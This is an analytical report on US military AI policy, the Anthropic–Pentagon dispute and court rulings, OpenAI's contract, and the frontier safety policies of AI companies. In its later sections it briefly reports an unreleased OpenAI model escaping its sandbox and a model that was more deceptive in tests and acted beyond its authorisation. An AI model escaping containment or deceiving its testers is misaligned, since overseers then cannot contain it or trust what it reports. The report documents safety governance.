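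The statement may be closer to the truth about American practice. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that the US military was not using AI to replace humans, but that its rivals aimed to. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied it. That could change with projects in development, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

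An official assurance can become the accepted meaning of a rule, so the wording matters. If the Pentagon later approves an armed jet ski that finds and attacks boats by itself, critics could cite this assurance to object, and officials could defend the decision by pointing to the directive's text.

### Speed and caution

The administration argues that military AI is a race. Hegseth wrote in the January memo that "speed wins". In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept deploying new systems. He also expects AI to protect troops and reduce harm to civilians.

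CSIS argues that soldiers are expensive and vulnerable, and that rescuing them can put many others at risk. After the loss of an American F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, the mission to recover its crew of two involved 155 aircraft. The think tank also argues that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. It therefore wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, and to evaluate the results systematically.

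Directive 3000.09 does little to hinder early experiments because it does not cover research, which Breaking Defense (2023) took to include field experiments. Much of the delay that CSIS describes arises because the armed services keep building separate and often incompatible software to coordinate their drones, a problem that looser rules on autonomous weapons would not fix.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that countries whose bases and airspace American forces depend on might withdraw access if an autonomous weapon killed their citizens. That risk would give an adversary a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident.

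Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. In the NOTUS interview, he added that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support the warning about friendly fire, since the Army had relied on automation while cutting its crews' training. But Gallego was writing about an update nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, and Trump's memorandum does call for testing. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 is stronger evidence. It would cut the office for operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive could still require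 realistic tests while the department lost many of the people who check them.

### What Congress might write into law

The House and Senate armed services committees each added rules on autonomy to their drafts of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year.

| Subject | House committee's draft | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Preserves human command responsibility and requires procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", human supervision and a way to intervene or stop |
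| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon must update its policy within a year | Puts the existing review process into law |
| Planning and targeting software | The Pentagon must write or revise guidelines | Bars AI from planning attacks without appropriate human judgement |

The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June, five days after Trump's memorandum. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the Republican majority accepted it. The committee broadly supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

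The draft is more specific than the directive about what human judgement requires. A system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, send its operators enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. These records could reveal drift that doesn't show on an approval form. Similar records might have drawn attention to Patriot's near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, twelve years before Patriot missiles killed friendly aircrew.

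The requirement for a way to intervene or stop may be the strictest. Taken literally, it could rule out a missile that nobody can recall, or a drone that completes its attack after jamming cuts the radio link. Its effect would depend on which weapons the final law covers and whether officials could waive it. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's waiver process, so it's unclear whether the process would survive.

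The bill was still before Congress in early December 2026, and the final version may differ from both drafts. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the directive's update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by making the human role in decisions to use force a legal requirement. The Pentagon could not then remove that requirement on its own, as it can when the requirement is only in a directive.

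### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, meaning one that sits under an existing command. In July he put unmanned systems under a single manager who reports directly to the Pentagon's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). By 30 September the plan had become a separate command under a four-star officer. It is to have "service-like authorities" and both buy drones and use them in operations, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt.

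A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who was running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule they issued on 30 November:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics
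- by 31 December, discuss the command's legal powers with Congress
- by 7 January 2027, send Trump the choice of commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability.

A new command of this kind needs legislation, and the Senate committee's draft would create one for robotics and autonomous systems. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The best guide to the command's budget is the $54 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing office that CSIS hoped would become the command's core. But the request is for the group, and Congress has not given that money to the command.

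The Pentagon is thus building the command before it has published new rules for the command's weapons. If Congress passed the House committee's deadline in December 2026, the updated policy would be due in December 2027, two months after the command is supposed to start work. Hegseth has also tried to speed up purchases of weapons that shoot down drones. In November he reissued guidance meant to shorten their approval process (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

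Combining purchasing with operations should help the command fix faulty drones quickly, because the people who use them can talk directly to the people who buy them. It could also leave fewer outsiders with a reason to object. The limit on Patriot after 2003 probably lasted because an outsider, the Air Force, enforced it on the Army. Under the 2023 directive, the new command would still need senior officials elsewhere in the Pentagon to approve its non-exempt autonomous weapons. An update that let the command approve these weapons itself would remove an important check, even if the wording on human judgement stayed the same.

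### Does the directive miss targeting software?

CSIS argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands it, while officials still apply Directive 3000.09 mainly to the drone. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether part of a munition or separate software.

Software that picks a target and sends a drone to attack it without anyone's approval arguably meets the existing definition. The definition depends on what the system can do, so it should not matter whether the computer is in the drone or at headquarters. Clarifying this would still be useful, and one sentence in the update could do it.

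The proposed definition would not cover a tool like Maven when a person approves each strike, because that approval is a further human intervention. It also would not have covered Lavender, even where Israeli officers approved its suggestions within seconds. CSIS writes that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is much broader than its own definition.

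The House committee's draft does cover advisory tools. It applies to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including the choice of targets and weapons. Clark called this a "big change". There is now a good case for a rule on such software, because the directive leaves it out and it may have affected many of the 2,000 strikes in the first week of the Iran war. No American autonomous weapon is known to have been involved in nearly that many attacks.

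The directive's senior review would be impractical for this software. Almost any map or database can influence an attack, and three senior officials could not examine every model when the Pentagon wants to replace models within 30 days of a new release. The House committee asks for guidelines instead. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these tools need legislative oversight "at a minimum". He thought it would be harder to loosen restrictions promptly as the tools improve.

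Useful guidelines would focus more on the quality of each check than on degrees of autonomy. They could set a maximum age for the information used to choose a target, require a second source for sites near civilians, and make units record how often reviewers reject a suggestion. If old data caused the strike on the school in Minab, a requirement to check recent images of the site might have prevented it. That requirement would be just as useful for a target list that people compiled by hand.

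## Limits AI companies set on military use of their models

At the start of 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta each had a written rule against some military uses of their AI. By February 2025, all three had deleted their rules, narrowed them or made exceptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also let the armed forces use its products but kept two prohibitions. It lost its Pentagon business in 2026 after refusing to drop them.

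A company's usage policy works differently from Directive 3000.09. It limits what the company will sell, and the company can rewrite it at any time. But customers have to follow it, and the company often can't see how they use its models.

### How the written policies changed

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with AI. Thousands of employees protested, and on 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Six days later it published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and similar tasks. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and US forces reportedly relied on its successor in the 2026 war with Iran.

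Until January 2024, OpenAI had a broader policy that prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The version it published on 10 January still required users not to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. The company said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. The news site The Intercept reported the deletion on 12 January. OpenAI had been supporting a Pentagon research agency's cybersecurity contest since August 2023, so some of its practice had arguably changed before the policy did. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones. If a system that shoots down drones is a weapon, OpenAI was by then interpreting its remaining ban narrowly.

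In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions for selected government agencies that allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept the general bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These changes loosened Anthropic's terms considerably, and they came before the company became known for refusing to go further.

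Meta's rules for Llama, a model that anyone can download, prohibit uses in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, but left the wording of the rules unchanged. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model despite the ban. Meta could not have stopped them, because it has no control over a model once someone has downloaded it.

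Google removed its entire list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, two executives announced new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI, but they did not mention dropping the weapons pledge. Reporters noticed the change the same day. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. That July, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts.

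In most of these cases, the companies changed their published rules or announced exceptions, so they revised their policies rather than drifting from them. But Google and OpenAI left outsiders to find the most important deletions, so employees and customers could not object beforehand. The largest contracts came after the rules had changed, whereas the Pentagon in 2026 tended to use new systems first and revise its rules later.

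### What Anthropic refused

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. He added that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic's main argument for the surveillance ban was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken the argument about reliability and strengthen the one about surveillance. The Aegis crews who kept their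 missiles under manual control likewise had two reasons, only one of which better software could remove.

Anthropic could not enforce either ban itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use. The bans also did not cover software that helps people choose targets, so Claude's reported role in planning strikes on Iran did not violate them as long as people made the decisions. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so as far as outsiders know, Anthropic was withholding a future option rather than a capability that troops already had.

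The Pentagon had accepted these bans before. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it the July 2025 contract. The Pentagon later changed what it was willing to sign, though Anthropic had not tightened its terms since then. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy memo required "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts for AI services.

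Relations got worse after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, reportedly with help from Claude. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the model's role. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to a ban. He argued that this was unworkable because a unit under attack could not wait for such a call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

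On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the risk label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

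### Two rulings on the same refusal

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed after Congress became concerned in 2010 about attacks through suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
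| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the label was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government was punishing criticism | The government was responding to a refused contract term |
| Control over Claude | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model | Anthropic shapes each new version through training |

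Much of the disagreement arises because the courts applied different laws. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that a company's motives do not matter under the 2018 law.

The majority's point about training applies to every AI company, since each one shapes its next model and could in theory use training to restrict what the military does. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason specific to the company. The unresolved contract dispute gave the majority a stronger reason, because a supplier that has objected to certain uses might train the next version to refuse them.

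Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law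 stands until a court decides otherwise. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported in September that the California ruling also remained in effect.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is that nobody may use the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract's published wording is weaker, since it allows all lawful purposes and bars using the technology to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

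The company says later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the contract, because it refers to them "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the published text does not prevent such loosening. The contract cites the directive's date, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The published text also lacks a "freezing clause", the standard device for holding a contract to the rules in force on the day it is signed.

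The appeal to Supreme Court precedent is less convincing. In one of the cases cited, a railway promised a couple free travel for life in 1871, and in 1911 the court refused to enforce the promise because Congress had since banned free passes. The case shows that a new law can make an old promise unenforceable. But a looser directive would permit the Pentagon to use more autonomy without requiring it to, so the Pentagon could still keep a promise stricter than its own policy, as it did under Anthropic's terms.

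Under the contract language OpenAI has published, its limit on autonomous weapons changes when the Pentagon revises its 2023 policy. An OpenAI executive said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing, but a court would start from the words both sides agreed to. Unpublished parts of the contract could change this conclusion, and The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI had released only snippets.

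A limit that refers to another body's rule changes whenever that body changes the rule. Here, that body is the Pentagon, which the limit is supposed to restrict.

| How a company writes the limit | Example | If the Pentagon loosens its directive |
|---|---|---|
| In its own fixed words | Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" | The limit stays the same |
| By adopting a dated text | What OpenAI says its contract does | The 2023 rules still apply |
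| By referring to current policy | What the published wording does | The limit loosens too |

Suppose a new directive let commanders launch vehicle-hunting drones without senior review. The contract would then allow OpenAI's models to direct those drones, even though OpenAI had not agreed to a change and the wording of its red line was the same. If the Pentagon kept the directive secret, OpenAI might not know about it. This is close to drift in Hacker's sense, because the contract's effect changes while its wording does not.

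Locking in the text of the 2023 directive would not have restricted the Pentagon much, because the directive does not require manual human control of autonomous weapons. A ban that applies only where policy "requires human control" may therefore never apply to an ordinary autonomous weapon. The ban would matter more for nuclear weapons, where American policy promises a human in the loop.

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as the contract. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model aboard the weapon, which the deal does not allow. This restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to work through jamming, but less so where the radio link holds, because a model in a data centre could choose targets and send orders to many drones. Such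 a system could be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

Cloud delivery lets OpenAI check how the Pentagon uses its models, which Anthropic could not do. It is less clear how much the safety software may refuse. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's AI contracts through a lawsuit, and one document includes a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that it had rejected the phrase and that the final agreement leaves it out, but a Justice Department lawyer at one point said the document was the signed contract.

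OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms within days, after public criticism. On 2 March it added that the Pentagon may not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. It announced no change to the sentence on autonomous weapons.

### The bar on switching models off

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, also restricts suppliers. Agencies must use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant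 waivers of up to a year.

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that, under the memo, a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over a safety concern. Microsoft had similarly withdrawn services from an Israeli defence ministry unit in 2025. The Pentagon has an understandable reason to prevent such withdrawals, because cutting off a planning tool during an operation could endanger troops who had no part in the dispute.

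The clause may affect OpenAI more than Anthropic. Anthropic already has no way to disable a deployed Claude model, but OpenAI runs safety software that can block requests. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over that software and could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. Ending a cloud service would prevent its use, and blocking a request does so on a smaller scale. OpenAI's terms, published three months before the memorandum, are hard to reconcile with it unless the Pentagon approves the safeguards in advance.

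It is less clear whether the memorandum prohibits written limits. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum refers to the "capability" to prevent use, which a contractual ban does not give a supplier that has no technical control. But officials could treat repeated insistence on such bans as conduct that conflicts with the policy.

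### Who should set the limits

The best argument for leaving these limits to elected governments is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar point in April, writing that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A supplier also knows little about the operations in which troops use its product, and a force that buys models from several companies could face conflicting rules.

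Google, OpenAI and Meta loosened their policies without any public vote, which supports this argument. Companies also have commercial motives for keeping a limit. The D.C. Circuit noted evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal, in an April order declining to suspend the exclusion (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store.

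This argument is strongest when the legislature has set a limit. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the main limit on autonomous weapons is therefore a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would fill part of that gap. A company would find it harder to justify refusing uses that Congress had debated and approved.

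The case for companies keeping limits starts with their knowledge of their own products. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposals on how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing military expertise. Similarly, a crane maker states a maximum load without claiming to run the building site. This reasoning applies better to weapons than to surveillance, where the dispute is mainly about rights. It would be more persuasive if Anthropic published failure rates that outsiders could check.

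Companies can also refuse without taking the decision away from the government. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the California court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot suggests that a limit set by an outside company may last longer than one the Pentagon sets for itself, although no supplier has the kind of authority over the Pentagon that the Air Force had over Patriot.

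One company's refusal does little to restrict the Pentagon if a competitor will sign. OpenAI made its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and other companies had continued Project Maven after Google left. If every leading company refused the same use, the limit would be much more effective, but it would also come closer to the corporate veto that Hegseth objected to. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

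Both sides accept that the Pentagon may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but they disagree about whether it may also exclude that supplier from other contractors' military work. A company deciding whether to refuse a use has to weigh its principle or its reputation against what it could lose. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, that could include sales to every contractor that wants to build the company's model into a Pentagon system.

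## Limits AI companies set on releasing their own models

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a frontier safety policy, which sets out when one of the company's own models would be too dangerous to release or develop further without extra protection. The company itself chooses the danger signs, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy and OpenAI had issued two. In August OpenAI was rewriting its second version.

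### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework work in roughly the same way. Each sets capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping people with modest resources make a biological weapon. Staff test new models for these abilities. If a model has one, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it and, for the most serious dangers, before developing it further. Senior people then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

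Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments and groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, to its newer models. This meant guarding the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and running classifiers, programs that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

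Under OpenAI's policy of December 2023, as summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing only those that rated high or lower. The company's leaders made the decision, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, big advances need the agreement of senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts these veto points among the commitments that matter most.

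The tests rarely show clearly how risky a model is. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

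In some of these cases Anthropic did more than its policy required. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it admitted that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### What changed between versions

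| Date | Version | Main change | Effect | How the company explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three | Looser | Gave reasons and listed requirements it had missed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and splits the one for automated AI research in two | Mostly stricter | Short log entry |
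| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops persuasion, adds misalignment in internal use, allows adjustment to rivals | Mixed | Blog post |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Log entry calling it minor |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause, adds risk reports and published goals | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting | Long public defence |
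| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Defines a doubled pace of research by models' capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Settles an ambiguity in favour of the higher bar | Log entry calling it a clarification |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | Short log entry |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | One sentence in the log |

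Most of these changes are easy to find in Anthropic's log. For smaller updates, the log usually links to a copy with the edits marked. It has no such copy for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the largest rewrites, so readers have to work out what was removed.

In the 2024 entry, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced a specified test without updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also failed to design one set of tests to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most. It then relaxed some of the requirements it had missed and concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility".

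Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3. The standard had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state, and the change also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Such people are hard to stop, but Anthropic found the requirement too broad only when it was about to take effect.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite drew more attention. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The change is smaller than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a very capable model if it judged that safeguards lowered the model's rating enough. It must now judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize"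 the risk.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety practices, called the new text clearly better but "underspecified". The new text addressed the danger that a model might act against OpenAI's wishes while staff use it internally, which the 2023 version had covered in one sentence. But OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

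OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could block a release, and addressed it instead through its terms of service for users. It published all these changes right before releasing a new model, o3, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Outsiders had almost no time to comment before OpenAI applied the changes.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, PC Gamer and other outlets reported that the pause commitment was gone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research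 organisation GovAI, called version 3.0 the most significant update so far.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding safeguards are mostly in the recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

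Anthropic said it changed the structure of its policy because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

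Both companies had also left themselves room to respond to competitors. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI must then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI used this clause, it would still be following its written policy, even if the change surprised its customers.

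### OpenAI holds back a model

In 2026 OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers run a model they do not yet trust. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a model called Astra had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

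On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was also more deceptive in tests.

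This is good evidence that a company can refuse to release a nearly finished product, but weaker evidence that a written threshold made it refuse. The three tracked categories in the 2025 framework are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. All three concern what a model can do, so a model does not cross a threshold by deceiving people or exceeding its instructions. Jain's "bar" may have come from the rewritten framework or from internal standards.

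OpenAI also gave up less by this refusal than it would have by abandoning a line of models. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*: sandboxes for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse after release. It said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The gap between October and November is consistent with that, but one delay does not show how much the requirements slow releases.

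In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 because of security concerns and approved customers one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Because the government slowed this release, the delay isn't evidence that companies' own policies work.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them. The company reaches the threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026),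 the doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling.

During the autumn, Anthropic's account of how close it was kept changing, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined its internal data.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it reported |
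|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | A central estimate just below 2, though more was "plausible" |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing to sell shares | It might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | That had already happened, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
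| 5 November | METR's two reports | Models probably improving about twice as fast as before; the threshold plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model alone had not met the threshold, though this was "uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall progress |

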